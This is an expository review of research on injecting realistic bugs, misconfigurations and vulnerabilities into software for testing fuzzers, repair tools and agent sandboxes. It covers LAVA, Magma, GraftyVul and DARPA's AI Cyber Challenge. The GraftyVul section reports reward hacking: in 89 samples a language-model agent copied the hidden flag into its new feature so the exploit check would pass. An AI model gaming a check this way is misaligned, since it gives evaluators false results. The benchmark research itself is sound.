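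Bug reports can also guide fault injection. *IBIR* (2020) describes a tool that looks for the code a report is probably about and applies common repair patterns to it in reverse. When the tool injected 100 faults for each real one, at least one of them scored above 0.5 for behavioural similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than half of the real faults. The same number of ordinary mutants did worse. Many of the tool's faults still behaved quite unlike their target, so a builder would have to generate many and select the closest matches.

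Language models also inject more realistic bugs when they are given information about real ones. *Synthetic Students* (2024) asked GPT-4 to write code with the kinds of bugs that computing students make. When the prompt gave no information about real bugs, 68.8 percent of the bugs were of types that did not occur in the students' code. The share fell to 9.6 percent when the prompt gave the frequencies of real bugs and to 6.4 percent when it gave a taxonomy of them. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a list of real bug types is easy to add to any prompt. GPT-4 also often inserted a comment describing the bug, which clearly marks it as injected.

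### Similar text, different failures

An injected fault can behave like a real one without closely matching its text. For example, the two faulty versions of the courier's fee function failed the same tests even though their code differed.

In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) give a Java example in which a programmer left out a check for a missing value, while a mutation tool kept the check but replaced its condition with `true`. The two versions behave identically, but their BLEU score is only 0.48. BLEU is a measure of text similarity from machine translation that counts the short runs of tokens two texts share.

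The researchers then made about 2.6 million mutants with four different tools and compared them with 592 real Java faults. They sorted the mutants into four groups by how similar their text was to the real fault, then calculated the share of real faults with at least one exact behavioural match in each group. The shares were 55.2, 55.6, 52.7 and 58.0 percent, from the least similar group to the most similar. The average Ochiai coefficient was 0.42 for the mutants closest to the real fault in text, 0.40 for the most distant and 0.41 for randomly chosen mutants.

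DeepMutation, one of the four tools, learned its changes from about 787,000 real bug-fixing commits. It produced an exact behavioural match for only 9.8 percent of the faults, compared with 65.1 percent for PIT, which uses fixed rules. PIT had an advantage because it made more than nine times as many mutants, but DeepMutation's mutants were also easier to kill.

Ojdanic and colleagues formed the four groups after excluding mutants whose text matched the real fault exactly and mutants that shared no failing test with it. Their results therefore cover only inexact matches and don't mean that copying a real fault is useless. The score also had little room to vary when they compared whole classes, because one small edit leaves nearly all the text unchanged, but they saw the same pattern within single methods.

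Two pieces of code can be similar in text but not in behaviour, or the reverse, because changing a single token can greatly change what a program does and the same computation can be written in many ways.

### Whether a fault reads like ordinary code

Programmers repeat themselves, so a statistical language model can predict much of what they write. Researchers call predictable code natural, and they measure how natural a line is by its entropy, the average surprise per token:

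*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *P*(token | its context)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. A token the model gave a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits of surprise, and one it gave a probability of 1/64 adds 6.

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, measured the entropy of lines of code in 8,296 bug-fix commits from ten Java projects. Among fixes that removed at most two lines, the faulty lines averaged about 1.7 bits more entropy than other lines. The difference shrank to about 0.8 bits when they included fixes that removed up to 30 lines, perhaps because many lines in a large fix are only indirectly involved in the fault. In one example, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`, and the fix reduced the line's entropy from 6.0 bits to 1.3.

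Some real faults, however, have low entropy. One programmer copied a line about `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line had low entropy because the model had already processed the original, and the correction increased the entropy by 5.75 bits. Entropy alone is also a weak guide for inspection. When Ray and colleagues ranked lines by entropy and inspected the top 5 percent, they scored only 17 percent better than with a random order, though adjusting for the type of statement raised this to more than twice the random score.

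Evidence conflicts on whether unnatural mutants are better substitutes for real faults, as they might be if real faults tend to be unnatural. Allamanis and colleagues preferred the least natural mutants and also spread them out across the code. In one comparison, they covered 70 percent of the real faults with 6 percent of all mutants, while random selection needed 13 percent. Jimenez, Titcheu Chekam and Cordy (2018), in *Are mutants really natural?*, selected mutants by naturalness alone and did no better than random selection. They found no link between how natural a mutant is and whether it helps to reveal real faults. Much of the gain in the Allamanis study may therefore have come from spreading the mutants across the code.

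Unnaturalness may still reveal that a fault was injected. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) reports that the change in a large language model's entropy separated correct repairs from wrong ones that pass the tests, more accurately than specialised tools did. So a fault that no test catches can still be detectable statistically. A builder could score the injected line and the project's own past bugs with the same model, and reject the line if it is far more surprising than any of those bugs. Aiming for the lowest possible entropy would also be a mistake, since real faults are on average a little unusual.

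### Faults that survive testing

Engineers who study dependability inject faults to see whether a system copes when one part is defective. They want these faults to resemble residual faults, which are defects that got past testing and code review into software people already use.

Durães and Madeira (2006) built fault-injection operators from field data. According to a summary by Gopinath and colleagues, the pair collected 668 faults from open-source C programs and found that 64 percent involved something missing, 33 percent something wrong and 2.7 percent something superfluous. Their operators imitate the common patterns by leaving out a function call, passing a wrong parameter or dropping a condition.

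In the single-place C fixes that Gopinath and colleagues studied, additions outnumber removals by about two and a half to one, compared with 24 to one in the data of Durães and Madeira. Some of the difference may come from what the two teams counted. When a programmer wraps an expression in a forgotten check, Durães and Madeira would count one missing construct, but the token comparison used by Gopinath and colleagues may record a replacement.

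Injected faults can copy the patterns of real faults and still be unrepresentative. In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013) ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, using operators based on such patterns. The systems' own regression tests consistently caught up to 72 percent of the injected faults. Developers would have found these faults before release, so they can't represent the faults that remain in released software. The number of faults that the tests missed also depended on the file and function that contained them.

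This suggests running the existing tests on every injected fault and keeping only the faults that pass them all. Equivalent mutants and changes to code that never runs also pass every test, so for each fault that remains, the builder should find an input on which the faulty and correct programs behave differently.

The filter is also only as strict as the tests, so even an obvious bug will survive in a module the suite never executes. It doesn't remove bugs that look artificial, either. The parcel locker bug that rejects exactly 7,919 grams would pass almost any test suite, although no programmer would have written it by accident.

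The records also give some idea of where residual faults occur. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 defects that users met after release with the same number that developers caught earlier in the same C, C++ and Java projects. They sorted the defects mainly by the text of the bug report, taking steps to reproduce and a description of the user's system as signs of a released version, and a failed automatic test as a sign of development. A manual check of 400 reports found 12 sorting errors.

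Defects that escaped were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. The code's history separated the two groups better than its structure did. In C and C++, the escaped defects also took longer to fix and needed more complex changes, while in Java the effort was more even between the groups. A defect could end up in the wrong group if a careful developer filed a detailed report on it before release, but the 3 percent error rate suggests that this was rare. A subtle flaw that a builder injects is more believable in an old function that many people have edited than in a tidy new file.

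### Injected faults in a running cloud

De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, observed what injected code faults did in a working system. They injected faults into the compute service, Nova, and the storage service, Cinder, of OpenStack, which is open-source software for running a cloud. One injector, ProFIPy, applied fixed rules. The other two were language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on 5,007 residual bugs from Python projects.

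Each of the 122 runs had one faulty function. An automated workload started a virtual machine, attached a storage volume, wrote to it and read the data back. The researchers checked the responses to requests, the logs and the final state of the machine, because a cloud can report success even when the volume it has just attached does not work.

All three injectors succeeded on 37 of the functions. Failures appeared in 19 of these with ProFIPy, 18 with DeepSeek and 22 with Qwen, so the totals were similar. The types of failure differed, most clearly on the 20 shared Nova functions:

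| Outcome on the 20 shared Nova functions | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service crashed at start-up | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Request reported success but the result was unusable | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The numbers are small, and De Rosa and colleagues present them as a description of one experiment. They did not compare the outcomes with real OpenStack failures. Even so, a fault that stops a service from starting is a poor imitation of a residual fault, which is one that escapes testing, because the first person to run the service would notice it. The models had learned from bugs that escaped testing but still produced such crashes in about a quarter of cases, probably because they often rewrote several statements at once, whereas ProFIPy usually changed one and left the service running. The procedure accepted any change that was valid code for the right version of Python. Keeping only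 the faults that survived testing would have removed the start-up crashes.

The location of the fault mattered here as well. When the two models altered the same function, they produced the same type of failure in 55 percent of cases on Nova and 71 percent on Cinder, but the damage spread equally far in 80 percent of cases on Nova and 88 percent on Cinder. Cinder's error handling kept many of the faults from spreading, regardless of which injector had made them.

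### Misconfigurations

A system with correct code can also fail because its settings are wrong. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin et al., 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations. Customers of a company that sells storage systems reported 309 of them, and the rest involved the widely used open-source systems CentOS, MySQL, Apache and OpenLDAP.

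Mistakes in parameter values made up 70 to 86 percent of the cases, depending on the system. Between 38 and 54 percent of those mistakes broke a format or range rule, so a checker could have caught them. The rest, roughly half, were legal values that did not suit the situation. In 12 to 30 percent of the parameter mistakes, two settings contradicted each other. Between 22 and 57 percent of all cases involved settings outside the system that failed, sometimes on another machine.

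For example, a database might accept at most 200 connections while the web server in front of it opens up to 500. Each setting is valid on its own, so neither program reports an error at startup, and the site works until traffic peaks.

Injectors mostly produce illegal values. ConfErr, which Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea introduced in 2008, draws on research into human error. It imitates typing errors by dropping, doubling or swapping letters, or by substituting a neighbouring key. It also makes structural mistakes, such as putting a directive in the wrong section, and some semantic errors that require knowledge of the particular system. The typing errors are realistic, but a misspelt directive usually stops a program from starting and an administrator corrects it within minutes, so it seldom remains in a working system for an agent to find.

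*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu et al., 2013) derived its errors from the program's source code instead. Its tool, SPEX, analyzes the code to infer constraints on each setting, such as its type, its range or its relation to another setting, and then injects values that break them. SPEX exposed 743 cases in which a system reacted badly, for instance by crashing or by silently ignoring the value. This method covers some conflicts between settings within one program. It can't produce a legal value that is wrong for the workload, because no constraint in the code forbids it, and it doesn't analyze a second program on another machine.

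Insecure settings are often legal values too. Many organisations now set up their servers with scripts, known as infrastructure as code. Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019), in *The Seven Sins*, searched 15,232 such scripts from open-source repositories for seven insecure habits, including passwords written into the script, administrator rights by default and services open to every network address. They found 21,201 instances, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. They reported 1,000 instances to the developers and received 212 replies, 148 of which agreed to a fix. The low response rate makes it hard to say how many of the others were dangerous. Half of the hard-coded secrets they traced had stayed in place for 20 months or more, so it is realistic for an agent to find a password in an old deployment script.

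To create the kinds of misconfiguration that injectors miss, a builder can start with a consistent setup and change one part as an administrator would, without updating the rest. The builder might move a service to a new machine and leave the old firewall rule open, or copy a test server's settings into production. Every value remains valid, and the mistake arises the way an ordinary one would. But because no program will report an error, the builder has to confirm on the running system that the old rule actually lets someone in.

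## Fuzzing experiments on injected vulnerabilities

An injected memory bug is easier to confirm than a misconfiguration, because a suitable input makes the program crash. Security researchers have used this to inject thousands of such bugs. Most are buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data. An attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes take over the program.

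The researchers wanted to use these bugs to compare fuzzers. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, usually made by altering ordinary ones, and checks for crashes. People used to compare fuzzers mainly by counting the bugs they found in real software, which doesn't show how many bugs the fuzzers missed. Collecting real bugs with known triggers was slow, and one set of fourteen took about six months.

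### How LAVA injects a bug

*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) described a tool that automatically adds buffer overflows to C programs. The tool first runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file goes, a technique called taint analysis. It looks for bytes that have little or no influence on which branch the program takes, that the program has left more or less unchanged, and that are still in a variable at some point in the run. Setting these bytes to any value doesn't change what the program does.

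In the paper's example, a function receives three numbers from the file, `a`, `b` and `n`. It compares `a` with a constant and uses `n` to set how many times a loop repeats, so both affect the program's control flow. The function barely uses `b`, which makes it a good trigger.

LAVA then looks for a later point where the program accesses memory. Here it is a call to `memcpy`, which copies data from address `s` to address `d`:

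```
memcpy(d, s, n+c);                          // original
memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n+c);  // with the bug
```

The comparison equals 1 if `b` matches the constant, which is the word "lava" written as a number, and 0 otherwise. A random four-byte value matches about once in 4.3 billion tries, so with almost any file the program adds zero to `d` and copies the data to the right place. If `b` matches, the program adds `b` itself, about 1.8 billion, and writes far outside the intended memory.

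The trigger bytes are often no longer available when the program accesses memory, so LAVA adds one function call, `lava_set`, to store them in a global variable and another, `lava_get`, to fetch them back. It then compiles the altered program, writes the constant into the right place in the input file and checks that the program crashes. Every bug that passes this check has a known location and a working trigger. In random samples of 2,000 candidate bugs per program, 38.7 percent passed in `file`, a tool that identifies file types, and 9.6 percent passed in the command shell `bash`.

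Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues argued that these bugs are realistic because they lie deep in real programs and real input files trigger them. They measured how far into a run LAVA captured the trigger bytes and how far in it used them, and found both points spread over the whole run. A bug finder must therefore handle the program's ordinary behaviour up to the capture. The use often followed soon after the capture, so the artificial storage step spanned little of the run.

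But these measurements cover only injected bugs, so they can't show that real bugs are similar. The injected bugs don't look much like real ones. A programmer wouldn't add a secret number to a copy address by accident, and anyone with the source code can find the injected bugs by searching for `lava_get`.

Experimenters can also control how hard an injected bug is to find by changing how many values trigger it. In one test, the researchers put 69 bugs into separate copies of `file` and ran a well-known fuzzer on each for five hours. The fuzzer found none of the 22 bugs that had either 1 or 128 triggering values, but it found 11 of the 14 that had about two million.

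The best-known collection, LAVA-M, has 2,265 bugs in four small Unix programs, and each bug is triggered only when the input contains an exact value. The same fuzzer found 16 of them in five hours per program, and a tool that solves equations to work out inputs found 27. LAVA-M became a popular benchmark, but *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that its bugs might not resemble real ones. By then LAVA's creators had shown that fairly simple techniques could find all the bugs in LAVA-M.

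One such technique is to extract every constant from the compiled program and try each one in the input. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) gave AFL, a widely used fuzzer, such a list for a newer set of injected bugs. AFL found 655 of 861 bugs with the list and 15 without it. Another technique is to split the four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons and keep any input that matches one more byte. A fuzzer that changes only the four input bytes being compared then needs at most 4 × 256, or 1,024, tries instead of 4.3 billion.

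### What triggers real vulnerabilities

*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 real memory-corruption vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue. Of the artificial bugs, 587 came from LAVA-M and 1,963 from Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding contest that mostly uses later versions of LAVA. Security experts wrote the other 119 by hand for the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest between automated vulnerability-finding systems.

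The researchers reproduced the real crashes and traced the conditions that an input had to meet on the way to each bug. Many of these conditions compare part of the input with a constant. The first three rows of this table give the types of constant, and the last gives the share of cases in which the program transformed the input before it reached the bug, all in percent:

| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | CGC | Real |
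|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer | 92 | 87 | 21.5 | 17 |
| Single character | 8 | 10 | 40 | 51 |
| Text string | 0 | 3 | 29 | 26 |
| Input transformed | 0 | 8 | 40 | 61.8 |

In real programs, the input usually has to match a character or a piece of text, not a four-byte number. The gap in the last row results directly from LAVA's method, which selects bytes that the program has not transformed. However, the standard for a transformation was low, since converting a character to an integer counted as one.

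A LAVA bug also occurs as soon as the input matches the trigger, whereas many real bugs occur only when the program is in a particular state. In CVE-2009-2286, a program copies text from a file into a 128-byte buffer, which overflows only if the text is too long, so a fuzzer can execute the faulty line thousands of times without causing an overflow.

The hand-written CGC bugs had more realistic triggers than LAVA's but a less realistic mix of types. Among the five most common kinds of memory corruption in the CVE catalogue, buffer overflows made up 76.3 percent of the entries, compared with 11.7 percent of the CGC bugs. Some of this difference may come from labelling, because many buffer overflows are also out-of-bounds writes, which were counted separately and were the largest category in CGC. Since buffer overflows made up most of these CVE entries, LAVA's restriction to them is less serious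 than it sounds, at least within memory corruption.

Geng and colleagues then altered one LAVA-M program, `base64`, to make its bugs more realistic. They ran AFL on each version five times, for five hours each. When they changed the constants to a realistic mix, AFL found many more crashes, because a single character is much easier to guess than a four-byte number. When they transformed the input before the comparison, AFL found nothing, but it had found so little in the original that the difference was not significant (p = 0.212). With both changes, AFL found more crashes than in the original (p = 0.005).

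So the more realistic bugs were easier for this fuzzer, even though critics usually complain that LAVA's bugs are too easy. A four-byte constant is easy to find if the fuzzer has a technique for it, and nearly impossible otherwise. The experiment was small, with one program and one fuzzer, and it counted "unique crashes", which can count the same bug more than once. Even so, it suggests that making bugs harder to find does not necessarily make them more realistic.

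### The main path

Bundt and colleagues, three of whom had helped create LAVA, ran a much larger experiment. They tested eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected bugs, four from LAVA-M and 16 from Rode0day, using 83.5 years of processor time. Some of the Rode0day programs were old enough to also contain known organic bugs, at least 50 in total. The fuzzers found thousands of injected bugs and none of the organic ones.

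The fuzzers' failure to find any organic bugs is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of these bugs show up reliably only with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program at an illegal memory access. The researchers had left it off because LAVA bugs crash without it. All 17 bugs they examined in `tcpdump`, which analyses network traffic, required command-line options that the contest didn't use, so no input file could have exposed them. In a later experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four organic bugs in `file`.

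The location of the bugs is better evidence. Bundt and colleagues took inputs that trigger 35 of the organic bugs and compared the code those inputs execute with the code the fuzzers had reached. In the database program SQLite, 34 percent of the code blocks on the way to the organic bugs were never reached by any fuzzer in any experiment. In `file`, the figure was under 1 percent (13 of 1,831 blocks), but the fuzzers still missed the bugs.

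An edge is a transition from one block of a program's code to another. Bundt and colleagues defined the main path as the edges that fuzzers typically discover within the first hour. After about that point, new edges become much harder to find. In the three programs with known organic bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs, including all of those in `file`, lay no more than one edge from the main path. A fuzzer had to get through at least two functions off the main path to reach the two organic bugs in `file` that don't need AddressSanitizer.

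LAVA injects bugs along the path a program takes when it processes an ordinary input file. A fuzzer also starts from ordinary input files, so it soon reaches code near most of the injected bugs and then only has to satisfy their trigger conditions.

A fuzzer that guesses constants very well but never gets more than one edge beyond the main path could find up to 172 of the 204 injected bugs, but it would find neither of those two organic bugs in `file`. A fuzzer that reaches remote code but guesses constants badly might find hardly any injected bugs and still have a chance at the organic ones. Clustering inflates the first fuzzer's score because the benchmark leaves out most of the work of reaching unusual code, which is often the hard part of finding a real bug.

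The organic bugs were far from the main path partly because developers had fuzzed `file` continuously for years and fixed what they found, leaving the bugs that fuzzers have trouble finding. A new bug might well lie on the main path. The experiment therefore shows that LAVA bugs poorly imitate the vulnerabilities that remain in well-tested software, but it is much weaker evidence about new bugs.

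### Harder triggers and deeper bugs

By the time of this experiment, LAVA's developers had already tried to make its bugs harder. In some of the Rode0day programs, the trigger depends on three values from the input, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a constant *C*. The program crashes if they satisfy one of these equations:

- *C*(*x* + *y*) = *z*
- *xy* − *z* = *C*
- (*x* + 2)(*y* + 3)(*z* + 1) = *C*

This should defeat a list of constants, since the intended solution doesn't contain *C*. But the second equation has a trivial solution. If *y* is 1 and *z* is 0, it becomes *x* = *C*, which is the old trigger.

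Bundt and colleagues found that fuzzers used such solutions on one bug in `tcpdump`. Angora, which tracks how input bytes reach a comparison, typically found the bug in about 100 seconds. QSYM, which solves equations for the conditions along a path, took a little over two hours. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days, probably because its list of constants included *C*.

The changes made the bugs harder to find overall. The median time to find a bug was about one minute in the easier LAVA-M programs, four minutes in the easier Rode0day programs and three hours in the harder ones. Three hours is still well within an ordinary fuzzing run.

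Another version of LAVA passes the stored bytes between functions in a local array instead of keeping them in a global variable. This looks more like ordinary code, but the trigger is still mostly a direct copy of the input, and the bug is still beside the main path.

LAVA can also place bugs at the edge of the code that fuzzers have reached. These bugs come without a triggering input, and some may be impossible to trigger. The fuzzers found one of the 97 such bugs in an image decoder. Nobody knows how many of the other 96 are hard to find and how many are not real bugs. Any automatic injection tool may lack proof that its bugs work unless it injects them along a known route, where they are easy to reach.

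*Bug Synthesis* (Roy, Pandey and colleagues, 2018) tried to create deeper bugs with a tool called Apocalypse. It reported that a leading tool needed up to about 240 times as many tests to find these bugs as to find bugs injected by hand. This result does not show how Apocalypse's bugs compare with organic ones. *HyperPUT* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) notes that Apocalypse, like LAVA, can inject bugs only at places that some earlier run has reached. Bundt and colleagues tested fuzzers on one program with four Apocalypse bugs. These were harder to find than LAVA's, but the fuzzers found all four.

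Felici and colleagues avoid the restriction by generating the whole program around the bug. They can nest the bug as deeply as they like and still know how to trigger it, though they acknowledge that the resulting bugs are not guaranteed to represent real ones. *Fuzzle* describes a similar tool that arranges function calls as a maze and can guard the route with conditions taken from existing vulnerabilities. These conditions are more realistic, but the program around them is still artificial.

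EvilCoder, an earlier tool, injects bugs by removing a program's existing security checks. These bugs are much closer in form to programmers' mistakes, since so many real faults are omissions. According to *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019), EvilCoder's weakness is its reliance on static analysis, which examines code without running it. The bugs inherit the limits of that analysis and may bias comparisons of other static tools.

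Someone who needs only one flaw for an agent sandbox can add it by hand. They can choose a rarely executed function, remove a check there and work out from the code which input reaches it. This is difficult for these tools.

### Using mutants to test fuzzers

*Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) proposed testing fuzzers on ordinary mutants instead of specially designed bugs. It argued that bugs injected by people are biased towards the kinds and places they think of, and bugs injected by tools towards the places the tools' analysis can reach. Collections of real bugs are biased too, because if developers used AFL before a release, the bugs that AFL finds easily are already gone. Mutation operators are applied everywhere they fit in a program, so nobody chooses the locations, and a fuzzer's designers can't tune it to a handful of patterns.

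They also overstated the earlier research when they wrote that it had comprehensively answered whether mutants represent real bugs. Gopinath's own 2014 study with Jensen and Groce had found that most small fixes match no standard mutation operator. The studies that coupled mutants to real faults also used tests that check a program's output, whereas a fuzzer normally detects only a crash or a hang.

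*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) carried out the proposal with 141,278 mutations, seven test targets and four fuzzers. Some of its 31 mutation operators were modelled on known security weaknesses, such as changing how much memory a program requests. To save time, the researchers first fuzzed each original program for 48 hours and ran the resulting inputs on the mutants. They then fuzzed the surviving mutants for another hour, combining into one program mutations unlikely to interfere with each other.

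The best fuzzer, AFL++, killed only 8.8 percent of the mutants. It never executed the code containing 69 percent of them, so the mutants were not clustered on the main path. But location only partly explains the low score. Görz and colleagues examined 100 mutants that had survived an additional 24 hours of fuzzing and judged that 84 changed the program's behaviour but were unlikely to crash it, 11 were equivalent to the original and only 5 might lead to a crash. A better search would not have helped with most of these survivors, because the fuzzer could not detect the fault.

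Most of the mutants that crashed were easy to trigger. Inputs that the fuzzers had generated on the original program accounted for 97.5 percent of all kills. LAVA was designed to avoid this by requiring that only a tiny fraction of inputs trigger each bug. Mutants remove the bias in location, but few in this experiment behaved like a vulnerability that goes unnoticed for years until one unusual file crashes the program.

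Görz and colleagues also checked by hand, for 100 recent CVEs, whether one of their mutations would reintroduce the flaw into the fixed program. They counted 71 as coupled. This standard is looser than coupling through shared failing tests, because a mutation counted even if it broke other things. For instance, one fix added a check that rejects a certain kind of input. A mutation that reverses this check admits the dangerous input but also rejects every valid input, which any user would notice at once. The result shows that a large set of mutants often includes one that restores a given flaw, but not that a typical mutant resembles a vulnerability.

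### Does the better fuzzer on injected bugs win on real ones?

Despite these differences, fuzzers could still rank in the same order on injected bugs as on organic ones. QSYM found the most injected bugs in 10 of the 16 Rode0day programs, but Bundt and colleagues could not compare this ranking with one for organic bugs because none of the eight fuzzers found any.

Geng and colleagues cite a case in which Angora found almost all of LAVA's bugs and AFL did worse, but AFL was more successful than Angora at finding some real vulnerabilities over eight 24-hour runs. These are selected examples, so they show that such a reversal can happen but not how common it is. The list of constants is another reason for caution, because it raised AFL's count from 15 bugs to 655 but would give little help with a real overflow that depends on the length of the input.

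Mutants did somewhat better on this point. AFL++ killed the most mutants, at 8.8 percent, followed by Honggfuzz at 8.7, AFL at 8.4 and libFuzzer at 7.5. Görz and colleagues report that this order largely agrees with earlier rankings, including one from a benchmark that reinserts known CVEs into current software. But the gaps at the top are small, 79 percent of the killed mutants were killed by all four fuzzers, and AFL's score was lowered because it crashed on most of one target's mutants.

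Fuzzing researchers have become wary of LAVA-M. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 26 used it. They call it flawed and note that recent papers often include it only for comparison with older results. Bundt and colleagues also advise against using LAVA-M, but would rather improve injected bugs than abandon them, because no other source provides so many bugs with known triggers.

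Nearly all of this evidence concerns memory errors and other faults that make a program crash. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues did not expect LAVA's method to work for logic errors or cryptographic flaws. A fuzzer that detects bugs by crashes would also miss a password file that every account can read, so its scores don't indicate how easily an agent would find such a file.

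## Vulnerabilities rebuilt from real ones

LAVA's bugs have artificial triggers and lie close to frequently executed code because a tool chose their triggers and locations. Researchers can avoid this by starting from a real flaw. They can undo its fix, port an old flaw into the current version of the same program, graft it into a different program, or ask experts to write a new flaw modelled on a past one.

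### Undoing a fix

Many security fixes add a missing check. This one stops a program from copying a message that is too long for the space reserved for it:

```
size_t len = read_length(msg);
if (len > sizeof(label)) return -1;   // added by the fix
memcpy(label, msg + 4, len);
```

Deleting the middle line restores the original overflow. FixReverter, a tool from 2022, automates this kind of edit to create bugs for comparing fuzzers. It looks for code shaped like a common security fix, such as a condition that makes a function return early, and removes the fix if static analysis suggests that a bug would result. The tool doesn't check the project's history, so some of these bugs may never have existed in the project, though they still have the form of a common mistake.

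For *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) worked from real bug reports to reinsert 118 old bugs by hand into the latest versions of seven open-source programs, a process they call forward-porting. Beside each bug they added a line of code that records when the program reaches the faulty code and when the input meets the condition for a fault. A fuzzer can reach a bug long before triggering it. Every fuzzer reached one bug in OpenSSL, a cryptography library, within 10 seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average.

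A real flaw can have a rare trigger without a planted constant, as a bug in the image library libpng shows. The code multiplies an image's width by its number of colour channels, adds one, and later divides by the result. For an image with three channels and a width of 1,431,655,765, the result is exactly 2³². That is one more than the largest value a 32-bit number can hold, so it wraps round to zero and the division fails. The bug comes from an ordinary failure to consider overflow, and the width that triggers it appears nowhere in the code.

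Porting bugs is laborious because a single commit may fix several bugs or only part of one. About a third of the fixes spanned more than one block, function or module. Even so, two undergraduates with no software security experience added more than 60 bugs in a semester.

Later changes to a program can also make an old bug impossible to trigger. Hazimeh and colleagues had triggering inputs for only 54 of the 118 bugs. The other 64 may be hard to trigger or may no longer be bugs. Some of the inputs came from fuzzers, so the confirmed set is biased towards bugs that fuzzers can find.

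The same seven fuzzers ranked differently on LAVA-M and on Magma, whose bugs are rebuilt from real ones. Over ten 24-hour trials on LAVA-M, AFL++ triggered 936 bugs, honggfuzz 825, and none of the others more than five. MOpt-AFL triggered three. On Magma, MOpt-AFL and honggfuzz did best in the 24-hour trials, and MOpt-AFL found the most bugs in the week-long ones. AFL++ did about as well there as plain AFL on most programs.

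### Grafting a flaw into another program

In *GraftyVul*, Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) moved flaws between programs, sometimes into a different programming language. The security company Nullify supplied flaws that a scanner had reported in its clients' code. Of five language-model agents, one described the flaw, one planned a similar feature in the new program, one wrote that feature, one attacked it and one reviewed the result.

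One example started from a published vulnerability, CVE-2018-25088, in a server that created database accounts by pasting the user's chosen password into a database command. A user could put a quotation mark in the password to end the quoted text early, then add other commands after it. The agents gave another web application a feature that sets up an account for each business customer and pastes in the password in the same way.

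A setup script hid a secret string, called a flag, where normal use of the program could not reach it. To show that a graft worked, the attacking agent had to read or change the flag using an exploit that succeeded on the altered program and failed on the original. The program's existing tests also still had to pass.

Of 1,361 completed runs, 301 produced a sample that passed the automatic check. People then inspected these samples and found that in 89 of them, the agent writing the flaw had found the flag in the running environment and copied it into the new feature, so the exploit only had to read it back. This is reward hacking by the tool that builds the test. Ram and colleagues removed these samples, leaving 212 in five languages.

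The researchers also measured how closely each graft matched its source, using ideas from research on code clones, which range from exact copies to code that does the same thing but is written entirely differently. Grafts are of the second kind, so comparing their text is of little use. The researchers instead had a language model summarise each flaw's mechanism, the sensitive operation that untrusted data reached, and the surrounding feature. They then compared the summaries by their distinctive words.

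A graft and its true source scored higher than a mismatched pair 93.9 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent when the same method used the raw code. Finding the exact source among all the candidates was harder. The closest match was correct for 16 percent of the grafts, against about 0.5 percent for a random guess, and the ten closest included the true source for 46.7 percent. Three people who matched 42 grafts to ten possible sources were right 59.5 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance.

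These scores show that the grafts kept much of what made each flaw distinctive, partly because the reviewing agent rejected grafts that didn't preserve the same three properties. The scores don't measure whether a developer of the new program would have made such a mistake. In a small trial, the researchers told the writing agent to produce an obviously contrived flaw, and a third of the attempts still yielded an invalid sample that passed review.

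### New flaws modelled on old ones

The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, held in August 2025. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source software, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark.

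The 48 scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Experts wrote most of them by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that language models could not recall them from training data. A few were real flaws that the organisers found while preparing the contest. The systems had to search the whole codebase in 16 projects and examine a recent change in the other 32. Eight of those changes had no injected flaw and were included only so that the systems could look for unknown ones.

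Although experts wrote the flaws, some signs that they had been injected remained. At least three were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking game, and a system could repair them just by deleting them. Size alone would also have separated the changes that contained an injected flaw, which ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, from those without one, which ran from about 3,200 lines to over a million.

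Many of the injected flaws were also easy to find. In a separate laboratory test, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C. The organisers had intended many of these to test repair, not discovery. Together, the finalists' systems found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed, often by working out what form of input the code required.

To test repair, Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents the triggering inputs, and between them the agents correctly fixed 36 of the 63 flaws. The finalists fixed 43 (68 percent), including 27 of those 36 and 16 that neither agent fixed. Every finalist team also found at least one previously unknown vulnerability. Together the teams found 25 in ten projects and repaired 12 of them.

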